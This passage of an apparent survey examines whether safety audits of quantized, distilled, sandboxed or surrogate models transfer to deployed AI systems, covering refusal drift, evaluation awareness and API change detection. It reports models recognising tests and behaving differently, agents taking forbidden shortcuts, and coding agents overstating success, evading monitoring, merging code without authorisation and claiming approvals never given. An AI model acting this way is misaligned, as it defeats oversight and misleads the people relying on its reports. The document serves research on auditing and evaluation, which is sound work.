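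At 4 bits, the rates themselves changed, and not always in the same direction. In the test that weakens refusals, the judge found harmful content in 24.2% of replies from 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B, up from 18.0% for the original. Measured by human labels, the increase was 19 points, with a wide margin of error. On a separate set of jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get round refusals, 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8%, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test. Since neither version is reliably more cautious, an auditor can't use one version's rate of harmful behaviour as an upper limit on the other's.

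Kaya then checked whether any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. Shuffling the rounding errors among the weights left the average shift close to zero, while reversing the sign of every error reversed the shift, so the effect depends on the pattern of the errors as well as their size. The popular 4-bit format Q4_K_M produced no shift in either Qwen2.5-3B or Llama-3.2-3B. With half of the rounding error applied, Llama-3.2-3B assigned almost the same probabilities to reference text but complied 5.8 points less often. Kaya concludes that each quantized build needs its own comparison with the original.

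Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether a compressed model that still gives good answers can be assumed to still be safe. Among 45 quantized versions of six models, nine refused harmful requests less often, by 12 to 68 percentage points, although their scores for answer quality fell by less than two points or rose. The largest drop, 68 points, was in a version of a one-billion-parameter Llama model whose quality score rose by 8 points. Seven of the nine were made with two methods, AWQ and GPTQ. No Q4_K_M version's refusal rate changed by more than 3 points according to the main judge, which fits Kaya's result for that format. The models were all fairly small, with at most about seven billion parameters, and language models did the judging.

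A different open model used as a stand-in can be further from the original than any of these copies, and so mislead an auditor more. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports that five models' refusal rates for harmful medical requests ranged from 10.2% to 74.9% at 16-bit precision. Quantization changed no model's rate by as much as the gap between the highest and lowest of these, though Meditron-7B's fell from 10.2% to 7.3% at 4 bits.

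None of these experiments compared a distilled language model's refusals with those of its teacher, the model it learned from. Distillation can change all the weights and the architecture, so there is no reason to expect a student to keep its teacher's refusals better than a rounded copy keeps those of its original. An auditor would have to measure the student's refusals separately.

### A guarantee for small compressed networks

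For small networks, mathematics can cover inputs that nobody has tested. Let f be the original network and f′ the compressed one, each with a single number as output. The strict requirement is that

|f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ ε for every input x in some region.

A guarantee that two networks differ by at most ε on every input in a region fails if even one input exceeds that limit. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) instead requires the limit to hold on at least a share γ of the region, measured by volume. If γ is 99.99%, the networks may differ by more than ε, and by any amount, on up to 0.01% of the region.

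SimCert obtains this guarantee by passing the whole region through both networks together. At each layer it calculates upper and lower bounds on the difference between corresponding neurons. This gives much tighter bounds than bounding each network separately and subtracting, because the weights are nearly the same and most of their effect cancels. Where pruning has removed a neuron, SimCert adds a dummy neuron that always outputs zero, so that the layers still line up. At the last layer, two linear functions of the input bound the true difference from above and below. SimCert then applies Bernstein's inequality to the mean and variance of these functions to calculate an upper limit on the share of inputs for which the difference can exceed ε. Earlier methods gave looser limits because they ignored the variance, which is small when two networks are nearly alike.

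Li and colleagues tried this on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, handwritten-digit classifiers with three or four layers of 1,024 neurons, and an image classifier with five layers of 2,048 neurons. They pruned the image classifier by between 1% and 15% and measured how much 30 randomly chosen pixels could change from a reference picture, on a scale from 0 to 1, before the guarantee failed. With 5% pruned and ε at 0.075, the guarantee held for changes of up to 0.310 under a strict check, and up to 0.372 when exceptions were allowed in 0.01% of the region.

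That is a modest gain, and the exceptions are a serious weakness because an attacker can aim for the 0.01%. Two models with close outputs can also make different decisions, since a difference below ε can still flip a near-tie between two classes. *Verified Relative Safety Margins for Neural Network Twins* (Baninajjar, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) studies the related problem of how robust two classifiers are relative to each other. SimCert handles only simple feedforward networks. Li and colleagues leave distillation and transformers, the architecture behind language models, to future work.

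### Faithful formulas and planted flaws

A surrogate can match its original very closely on average and still miss what an auditor is looking for. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) ran a blinded test that can be used to check for this. They trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial to predict patients' outcomes after six months, then made three flawed copies of each. One copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third had an implausible jump in predicted risk at a cut-off, such as a particular age.

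GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could get predictions for imaginary patients it described, but it couldn't see the models' internals and wasn't told which ones had flaws. Each audit had to produce a list of problems and a surrogate, which was an explicit formula for the model's predictions, making this a form of distillation with a formula as the student. The formulas had a median of 128 terms and matched the models' log-odds on later patients with an average R² of 0.976. A simpler 42-term formula fitted by an analyst scored 0.959.

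GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits of flawed models. All three misses were on the same model, whose reversed risk factor had the smallest effect of any. But GPT-6 Astra found the flaws by querying the audited models, and Liu and Yang scored its list of problems separately from its formula. Nobody tested whether a person with only the formulas would have found any of the flaws.

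A surrogate can have a high R² against the original model and still miss a flaw that affects a small group of patients. Suppose a flaw lowers the log-odds by 1 for 6% of patients, about the size of the smallest subgroups in the study, and the model's log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.5. A surrogate that ignored the flaw but matched everything else would still have an R² of about 0.97. An auditor could not tell from that score that the surrogate was wrong about 6% of the patients.

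The audits also produced many false alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed a test the two had set in advance. Most of those were real but small features of the model. Liu and Yang could not find 15% of the 1,089 problems in the model at all, though some of these may hold for one particular kind of patient. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws, but they knew what kinds to look for when they wrote it. GPT-6 Astra's prompt also listed the three kinds, so its success is little evidence that it would find flaws of an unexpected kind.

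### Checking a surrogate in the job it will do

Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, explain why average accuracy is a poor guide when people use a surrogate to choose something. They study surrogates that pick the most promising of many designs, such as settings for training a model, when testing every design properly is impractical.

Suppose a developer uses a surrogate to pick, from 1,000 candidate system prompts, the one that should lead to the fewest harmful replies. Each prompt independently has a 0.1% chance of being one for which the surrogate predicts far too few harmful replies. A random check of 50 prompts would probably miss this error. But if any of the 1,000 candidates is such a prompt, its false score puts it at the top, so the developer picks a bad prompt with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%.

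Ma and Zhao recommend that auditors "audit the workflow, not the distribution." The auditor repeatedly draws a fresh pool of candidates, uses the surrogate to select one, and tests only that one on the real system. If about 300 selected candidates in a row pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of future selections will fail. A random sample of candidates can't give this assurance with anywhere near as few tests, because it rarely includes the cases the surrogate would select.

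Ma and Zhao tested two surrogates built from the same recipe. One overestimated 24.7% of random candidates by more than a set tolerance and the other 25.2%, so an ordinary audit would have rated them equal. When each was used to pick candidates from pools of 1,000, the picks made with one were never overestimated beyond the tolerance, while those made with the other always were. Ma and Zhao therefore limit approval to one trained model in one use, and the approval ends when somebody retrains the model or the candidates change. Kaya's comparison of rounding errors supports similar limits for quantized chat models, since two builds of the same size can behave differently.

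The evidence comes from tuning small prediction models and choosing network designs, not from language models. But the rule suits a common practice in security testing, where auditors search for harmful prompts on an open model and hope that those prompts also work on a closed one. They can run the prompts that rank as most dangerous on the open model against the deployed system and count how many succeed. This measures how useful the open model is for finding attacks. It can't show that the deployed system is safe, because a prompt that fails on the open model may still work on the deployed system.

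### What each comparison measured

| Study | What it compared | Nearest formal notion |
|---|---|---|
| Chlenski and colleagues | Log-odds and attributions on benchmark questions | Correlation over a class of tests, weaker than testing equivalence |
| Kaya | Rates of harmful replies over fixed sets of prompts | Approximate testing equivalence, averaged over prompts |
| Kadadekar | Refusal rates and quality scores | Equality of benchmark totals |
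| *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* | Refusal rates at three precisions | Equality of benchmark totals |
| Liu and Yang | A formula's predictions and a model's, on later patients | Average distance between outputs |
| Li and colleagues | Outputs of a network and its compressed version | Closeness within ε for one step, on a stated share of a region |
| Ma and Zhao | A surrogate's choices and their true value | Adequacy for a single decision |

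None of these studies establishes that two models are equal on all inputs. The strict requirement that SimCert relaxes comes closest, because it covers every input in a region, but it guarantees only that the two models are close. Kaya treats two versions as equivalent if their rates differ by less than five percentage points. That margin is reasonable for a behaviour that occurs in a quarter of replies, but far too loose for rare harms.

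### Whether the mechanisms must agree too

Some researchers think that a surrogate should also work like its original internally, because behavioural tests cover only the inputs that testers tried. Two models that reach their answers in the same way will probably agree on untested inputs too, but models that agree for different reasons may disagree where those reasons conflict. Anyone who uses an open model to explain a closed one also needs the two to work alike internally.

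The opposing view is that an audit finding about behaviour applies to the original if the surrogate behaves the same way, whatever their internal differences. Equivalences from trace equivalence to bisimulation are defined without reference to how a system computes its next step, so two bisimilar systems can have quite different code. On this view, internal similarity is at most indirect evidence about behaviour, and is useful only to the extent that it predicts behaviour.

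Similarity between models' internals has so far been a poor predictor of whether their answers depend on the input in the same way. Attention patterns show how strongly a language model draws on each part of its input, and researchers often take similar patterns as a sign that two models work alike. Among the five open models whose internals Chlenski and colleagues could inspect, average attention to each sentence agreed with a median r² of 0.904. But one model's attention predicted another's attributions, which measure how each sentence affects the answer, with an r² of only 0.002. This is partly because attention is never negative, so it can't show whether a sentence pushes the answer towards "true" or "false". Attention predicted the size of the effect somewhat better (r² of 0.199), partly because every model attends to the question and deleting the question changes any model's answer.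 Deleting a sentence also moved the models' internal states by similar amounts (0.843) but in poorly matched directions relative to the answer (0.201).

A quantized model can also closely resemble its original internally yet refuse far less often. In many chat models, a single direction in the internal activity largely controls whether the model refuses. Kadadekar found that this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original's (1 means identical) in every quantized version examined, including versions that had lost most of their refusals. Kaya found that rounding pushed models along this direction whether or not their refusal rate changed. *Silent Alarm* (2026) proposes a more detailed, layer-by-layer comparison of how models represent danger at different precisions. Such a comparison could help testers find likely problems, but the earlier failures are a good reason not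 to let it replace the tests. Even direct access to weights added little for Liu and Yang, whose formulas for two small neural networks reached an R² of 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them.

For findings about what a model does, the evidence therefore favours comparing behaviour on the relevant inputs, but explanations are harder to carry over. Chlenski and colleagues checked how often an open model, Qwen 2.5-14B, relied most on the same sentence of a passage as GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where Qwen's answer depended most heavily on one sentence, the two matched 82% of the time, against 47% on the rest and 29% by chance. The match was this high mainly when the models gave the same answer. Within that third, when a closed model got a prompt wrong and Qwen got it right, the match fell to between 40% and 49%, so the open model was least useful for explaining the closed one's mistakes.

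## Sandboxed copies: the same model in a different environment

A sandboxed copy of the deployed model has the same weights as the product, so it avoids every problem that comes from compressing or distilling a model. Its results may still not carry over to deployment, because an agent's behavior also depends on the tools, files, users and networks it deals with, and a sandbox replaces most of these. The stakes change too, since deleting a fake customer database harms nobody. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) makes the case more generally.

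### Which histories a sandbox can reach

Write a session as a history o₁a₁o₂a₂…, where each o is something the environment shows the model, such as a user's message or a tool's output, and each a is the model's next action. The probability of the history is a product of two kinds of factor:

P(history) = E(o₁) × π(a₁ | o₁) × E(o₂ | o₁a₁) × π(a₂ | o₁a₁o₂) × …

E describes the environment. π is the model's policy, its rule for choosing the next action from everything it has seen so far. If the sandboxed copy S runs with the same settings and instructions as the deployed system D, the two share π and differ only in E.

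A finding about what the model does after one particular history therefore also applies to the deployed agent. If the copy deletes files half the time after a certain exchange, the deployed agent will also delete them half the time after that exchange. But the overall rate of deletions may differ between the sandbox and deployment. Suppose an agent deletes files without asking in 20% of sessions where a tool fails and in 1% of other sessions. Its overall rate is 1.2% in a sandbox where tools fail in 1% of sessions, but 6.7% in deployment if tools fail in 30% of sessions there.

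If a sandbox's tools fail less often than live tools, an auditor who knows the live failure rate can correct for the difference by giving more weight to the sandbox sessions with failures. But if the sandbox's tools never fail, there are no such sessions to reweight. Every session with a tool failure is then outside the evaluation support, which is the set of histories that the evaluation can reach.

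### Liu's argument

Liu, in *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions*, works out what follows when deployment goes beyond the evaluation support. The argument has four premises:

1. The evaluator follows a fixed procedure and sees only transcripts.
2. The claim to certify is about deployment, namely that the risk there is at most some level r.
3. Deployment can reach a set B of histories that the evaluation never reaches.
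4. The policies the model might have include some that differ from each other only on B.

An unsafe policy can match a safe one everywhere except in B, the situations that arise in deployment but never in the sandbox, and fail whenever it reaches B. The two policies produce the same transcripts with the same probabilities under evaluation, so any rule for judging transcripts passes them equally often, however many runs it uses. If 5% of real sessions reach B and the permitted risk is 1%, the evaluator may certify a system with five times the permitted risk.

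If the evaluation does reach B, but only with a small probability ε per episode, the auditor can detect a failure there, but Liu shows that this takes at least on the order of 1/ε episodes. For ε = 0.0001, the chance that n episodes all miss B is 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 30,000 episodes. With 3,000 episodes, the chance of at least one encounter is 26%. One encounter is enough only if the policy always fails on B and the auditor recognises the failure. If the policy fails in one encounter out of ten, the auditor needs about 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

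Better statistics can't remove this limit, because the two policies differ only in episodes that reach B. But an auditor who suspects that tool failures cause trouble can make the tools fail in every episode, which raises ε from 0.0001 to 1 for that kind of history. An auditor who doesn't know which histories to test still needs about 1/ε episodes.

The fourth premise is the one to dispute. It means only that an unsafe policy of this kind is possible, regardless of how likely training is to produce one. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a closely related theorem that also assumes there are policies that agree on all tested histories and diverge elsewhere. The conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption. Santos-Grueiro accepts that the result is conditional rather than a universal impossibility, and supports the assumption with a small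 language model that behaves in this way. This example proves that such models can exist, but not how common they are among models that nobody designed to behave this way.

Santos-Grueiro also gives a toy simulation in which an agent crosses a 10 × 10 grid with deadly lava. Guardrails always surround the bridge in the evaluation layouts but only half the time in deployment, though the lava is just as deadly. One agent avoids lava whatever it sees, while the other takes a risky shortcut when there are few guardrails. Each agent ran 100,000 episodes in each setting.

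| Agent | Failures in evaluation | Failures in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes shortcuts without guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

In evaluation, the first agent failed nine times and the second eight, so the worse agent had the better score. To reach a 48% failure rate overall in deployment, the second agent must fail on about 97% of the layouts without guardrails. This is unsurprising, since the simulation's designer wrote the shortcut into the agent, but it shows that a test's size matters little when the test never includes some of the conditions found in deployment. If one evaluation episode in 10,000 had lacked guardrails, there would have been about ten such episodes among the 100,000, and the second agent would have failed nearly all of them.

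A gap like this can arise without any intention to deceive. Santos-Grueiro describes a third agent that relies on guardrails to find its way and gets lost without them. An auditor who sees only the evaluation can't distinguish this agent from the other two.

### How well models recognise tests

The guardrails matter because the agent can use them to recognize which setting it is in. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much such cues can change the model's actions. If the cues carry I nats of information about whether a session is a test (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and tests and real sessions are equally common, the total variation distance between the model's actions in the two settings is at most √(2I). The guessing result for total variation distance gives a limit that is easier to measure. If the best possible detector, shown everything the model sees, can correctly tell tests from real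 sessions only 55% of the time, the probability of any action differs between the two settings by at most 0.10.

Ordinary evaluations are far from that limit. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify its own sessions. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of sessions from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. With a gap of more than 0.93, the bound places almost no constraint on how differently the model could behave. Much of the gap came from obvious signs of testing, such as exam-style questions.

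*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models on 746 transcripts from evaluations and real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the evaluation as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best. In June, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no recognition of evaluations to near the American level within a few months.

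Both measurements rely on asking a model whether a transcript is a test. A model that can answer correctly may never consider the question while it works, or may consider it without changing its behaviour. Evidence on whether recognising a test changes behaviour is much more mixed.

Several results suggest that recognizing a test changes a model's behavior little. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues, which found a compliance gap of more than 1% between the two contexts in only five of 25 models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models act much the same whether or not they mention being tested. That finding covers only models that mention it. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review, Anthropic's Mythos has acted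 on recognizing a test without any trace of this in its written reasoning.

Newer models give more cause for concern. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Anthropic's models in an environment that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.1 took it in 57% of runs, and in 53% when a line at the start of the prompt identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, the same line cut the rate from 34% to 7%. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if Fable 5.2 recognised a sandbox as clearly as it did this benchmark, tests there would understate its rate of shortcuts by a factor of almost five.

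In Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states also found signs, in 43% of transcripts, that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The share for Opus 5.5 was 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the published figures don't give the size or direction of the effect, so a reader can't tell whether to adjust the safety results up or down.

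It is uncertain whether a model behaves better or worse in a sandbox than in deployment. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Its success rate rose substantially when it was told the evaluation's correct purpose and fell substantially when it was told a wrong one. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly also had the largest gaps between evaluations and real work.

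The evidence may look mixed because a model's behaviour depends on what it takes a test to measure, as well as on whether it detects the test. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour announced a test and also mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour, which is a strong hint about what the graders want. A model that detects a test but misclassifies a safety test as a puzzle may ignore a restriction that it would follow in deployment. An auditor therefore can't treat sandbox results as either a cautious or an optimistic estimate without measuring the gap for that model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked so often on being tested that the results were unreliable.

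### Simulated lights and real ones

A sandbox can also mislead when the agent does exactly the same thing in both places, because the world responds differently. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, measured this in a home with smart lights. They ran the same scenarios in a simulator and on the real devices, and gave each run a verdict of pass, fail or abstain on a stated property, such as "the light is off 0.1 seconds after the command". The verdict is "abstain" when the evidence is missing or the instrument isn't good enough. For a scenario x, write V_S(x) for the simulator's verdict and V_D(x) for the verdict on the deployed system. Leaving out pairs with an abstention, which they count separately, they define

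verdict fidelity = P(V_S(x) = V_D(x))

false clearance risk = P(V_D(x) = fail | V_S(x) = pass).

The share of clearances that are false matters more for safety than verdict fidelity, and it can be high even when verdict fidelity is also high. Suppose a simulator correctly fails 980 of 1,000 scenarios and passes the other 20, ten of which fail in reality. Its verdict fidelity is 99%, but half of its clearances are false.

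In the main experiment, the simulator passed all 240 trials with a single light. Camera footage showed that in 42 of them the real light was not yet in the right state at the moment of the check, a false clearance risk of 17.5%. These failures lasted less than a second and occurred only in checks made within a quarter of a second of switching a light off. The real system's results on the same 240 trials varied by property.

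| Property checked | False clearances in 240 trials |
|---|---|
| Completion, as the software reported it | 240 |
| State of the light, as the software reported it at the chosen moment | 20 |
| State of the light, as the camera saw it at the chosen moment | 42 |
| State of the light once everything had settled | 0 |

Each of the four properties could be described as "the agent turned off the light". An auditor would have judged the simulator perfect after recording only the settled state, but useless after recording only reported completion. A claim that a sandbox matches the product therefore has to specify when the auditor measures the behavior and with what instrument.

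Checking against a second simulator did not expose the first one's errors. Zhan and colleagues replayed 160 of the trials in the second simulator, and the results matched on every trial that both could evaluate. Where the second simulator could evaluate what the camera saw, it passed 21 trials out of 120 that had failed on the real light. Two surrogates can agree because they omit the same thing, and here both omitted the time a lamp takes to go dark.

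Measurements on the real devices helped predict further false clearances. Zhan and colleagues used earlier trials to estimate the risk of a false clearance for each property and stage. They then applied these estimates unchanged to a door sensor that switched on a lamp, a combination they had not yet measured physically. In all eleven sessions, the estimates predicted better than a baseline that ignored which property was being checked. A simple lookup of each device's past delays predicted better still in seven of the eight sessions with controlled lighting.

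The smart-home setting is good for isolating the environment's share of the problem because a fixed plan issued the commands in the 240 trials, so no model could have recognised a test or chosen different actions. When a live agent chose the actions in 32 further trials, the camera found 12 false clearances of the same kind. The 17.5% rate depends on how many checks the researchers made at very short delays, so it is not the rate users would experience. Two other sites, an office and a second home, had no false clearances in 200 trials on the properties they could measure, but their cameras were too slow for sub-second checks. A lamp that turns off a moment late is also harmless. The experiment supports checking simulated passes against the real system separately for each property. It provides no figure that an auditor of coding agents could use, and no evidence about rare or deliberate misbehaviour.

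### Assumptions that would close the gap

Liu uses the term "bridge assumptions" for facts that would connect evaluation histories to deployment histories. Liu names three kinds: wider evaluation support, structural restrictions on the policy, and trusted evidence other than behaviour. In Mansouri and Arai's terms, each splits a mixed group of systems that would have given the same test results.

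A structural restriction rules out the policies that behave differently on B. One candidate is training that stops a model from using cues about whether it is under test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, tried this on open models with three kinds of built-in misbehaviour: flattering agreement on scientific questions, insecure code and leaks of private data. The training reduced the misbehaviour without measurable loss of usefulness. In some cases, though, the cue remained readable inside the model, and in some the misbehaviour returned as training pressure increased. Santos-Grueiro concludes that such training makes test-dependent behaviour harder to maintain but cannot guarantee its absence.

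Restricting the software around the model is often more dependable than testing a sandboxed copy. If the deployed agent's credentials do not allow it to delete files, it cannot delete them whatever its policy, even after histories that no test covered. The auditor has to check the permissions instead of the model. This works only for harms that permissions can block, which excludes bad advice and most forms of deception.

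Evidence other than behaviour would mostly come from a model's internal states. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that every model it studied internally distinguishes evaluation from deployment at some layers, so auditors have a signal to look for. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues on a model that acted differently when it recognised a test. They adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. They could tell that the adjustment had worked because they already knew how the model behaved in deployment. An auditor testing a new model would lack that knowledge and would have to trust the adjustment.

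Statistical bridges need a measured relation between the two sets of histories. *MMLA* (2026), a design for systems that keep learning in use, accepts only three such bridges. The first is a demonstration that evaluation and deployment histories have the same probabilities. The second is reweighting, which requires that every history possible in deployment also be possible in evaluation, with a known limit on the weights. In the tool-failure example, sessions with a failure would have a weight of 30%/1% = 30, and only 100 of 10,000 sandbox sessions would bear on the most dangerous case. The third is a certified bound on the total variation distance between the histories, which limits how much higher the risk can be in deployment. This bound is hard to obtain because auditors cannot estimate the distance between long transcripts by counting samples. If none of the three is available, *MMLA*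 gives no estimate for deployment.

### Realistic environments and real conversations

Developers can reply that Liu's gap widens as evaluations become more artificial, and that they can now build evaluations from real conversations. At OpenAI, Williams and colleagues take the opening of a real conversation with an earlier model, up to one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. They then grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and use the rates as forecasts. The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations.

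This removes most of the signs of a test. On three measures of how much GPT-5.2 recognised or reasoned about being evaluated, the simulated sessions were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones, while traditional alignment evaluations scored from 18 to well over a thousand times as high as real use. The simulation's predicted rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and model release. When a rate changed by at least half between releases, the simulation predicted the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts on the same categories.

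For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted rates no better overall than assuming they would stay the same as the previous model's. Its largest error was for a habit of using the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, a factor of 21. Although the simulation used the right model and real conversations, Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

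An agent's environment is harder to imitate because the agent reads and changes files, code and services. Williams and colleagues used a second model to simulate the tools, giving it access to the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. Another model then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A better detector might still find a difference, and only the best possible detector would yield a bound on behaviour.

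Outside auditors can use the method with public data, but the forecasts are less accurate. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent private data.

Real conversations widen the evaluation support, but only to histories that users have already reached with an earlier model, plus one reply. A new tool or ability leads to histories that no old conversation contains. Rare events are also likely to be missing. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of one million would have less than a 10% chance of including. They recommend keeping traditional stress tests for such cases, which means relying again on tests that models recognise.

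Auditors can also study the deployed system's own sessions instead of a sandboxed copy. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of overstated success in about 2% of them and of evading monitoring in about 2%. Some agents merged code without authorisation or claimed approvals they never received. Because the sessions come from deployment, no difference in environment can distort these figures for the sessions they cover. But 8,600 sessions have only a 58% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10,000, and any failure an auditor finds this way has already happened to a user.

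## Checking that the service still runs the audited system

An audit describes a system as it was when the auditor tested it. To apply a finding to today's users, we have to show that the surrogate behaves the same as the system deployed at the time of the audit (D₀), and that D₀ behaves the same as the system that answers users now (D₁). The second claim fails if the provider has since changed the model, its numerical precision, its prompt or its routing. Errors from the two comparisons add up, so we learn little about D₁ from even a perfect surrogate for D₀ if D₁ has drifted far from D₀.

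### What changes, and what outsiders can see

Providers can make such changes without telling anyone. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, distinguish changes to the model, such as retraining or quantization, from changes around it, such as a new system prompt, safety classifier, search tool or routing rule. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 that followed unauthorised or faulty changes to the system prompt of the chatbot Grok. Users can't detect these changes by measuring speed and uptime. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, point out that an endpoint, the address where customers' software sends requests, can look healthy while the model behind it changes.

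An unchanged model name also doesn't guarantee that the service still runs the audited system. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

Abraham and Bucknall examined what nine companies that serve their own models disclose. All nine offer versioned model names and seven publish numerical safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request is the one in the safety report. Anthropic came closest by naming a fixed version that customers can call, but some of its dangerous-capability scores are the highest across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Six of the nine also have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so. The survey covers only public information, so some providers may keep much better records internally.

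### Tests for equal output distributions

An outsider can still compare the service's answers with those of a reference, which can be a trusted copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced the approach that most later work builds on. The tester collects answers to chosen prompts from both the service and the reference, then uses a statistical test to check whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same probability distribution. This amounts to testing trace equivalence on those prompts, up to a maximum answer length.

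The test works as follows:

1. For two answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same token.
2. Average this count over pairs of reference answers (A), pairs of answers from the service (B), and mixed pairs (C).
3. Calculate A + B − 2C. If the service matches the reference, mixed pairs agree as often as the others and the result is close to zero.
4. Shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate. Raise an alarm if the real result is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, which keeps false alarms to about 5%.

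With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test typically caught a quantized or watermarked model about three times in four (median power 77.4%). It was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, using a stricter false-alarm limit of 1%, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published, some by more than an entirely different model would have.

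Counting matching positions works well with small samples but misses some differences completely, because the result depends only on how often each token appears at each position. In the session-routing example with ten requests, the ten answers can be treated as one string. Each answer is "comply" half the time under both systems, so the distance this test estimates is exactly 0, although the best observer can tell the systems apart 99.9% of the time. Counting identical strings would reveal the difference, since two sessions of the deployed system match half the time, while two sessions of the surrogate match only once in 1,024 times. With long free text, though, identical answers are so rare that this count needs far larger samples.

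Running such comparisons regularly can show when a service changes. Leshin and colleagues built a monitor that does this with a fixed set of prompts. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a method that costs about a thirtieth as much as alternatives and has been run on 131 endpoints.

The rank-based uniformity test needs only one answer per prompt from the service, but many from a trusted local copy of the model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send 100 prompts to the service and generate 100 local answers to each. The local model ranks the possible tokens at each position by probability, and an answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. They then compute the percentile of each service answer's score among the scores of the local answers to the same prompt. If the service runs the same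 model, all percentiles are equally likely, so a cluster at one end is evidence of a change. The method works only for open models because the tester needs the weights. It checks the distribution of only one score, so two models could in principle differ and still pass.

To measure the test's power, Zhu and colleagues simulated services that send some share of their requests to an altered version, and averaged the alarm rate over all shares from none to all. A test that could not detect the alteration would average about 0.05, its false-alarm rate.

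| Original model | 4-bit copy | 8-bit copy | Hidden prompt that weakens safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.86 to 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.64 | 0.13 | Not tested |
| Mistral-7B | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.89 to 0.90 |

For two of the three models, the test was no better than chance at detecting 8-bit copies. How much this matters depends on what the audit found, since Kaya's 8-bit copy preserved the original's overall rate of harmful replies much better than its replies to particular prompts.

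Tests can also react to trivial differences. One provider's software dropped the space at the start of each answer. When Zhu and colleagues ran Gao and colleagues' test on those answers, it raised an alarm every time. Restoring the space reduced the alarm rate to 21%.

### Tests of a single property

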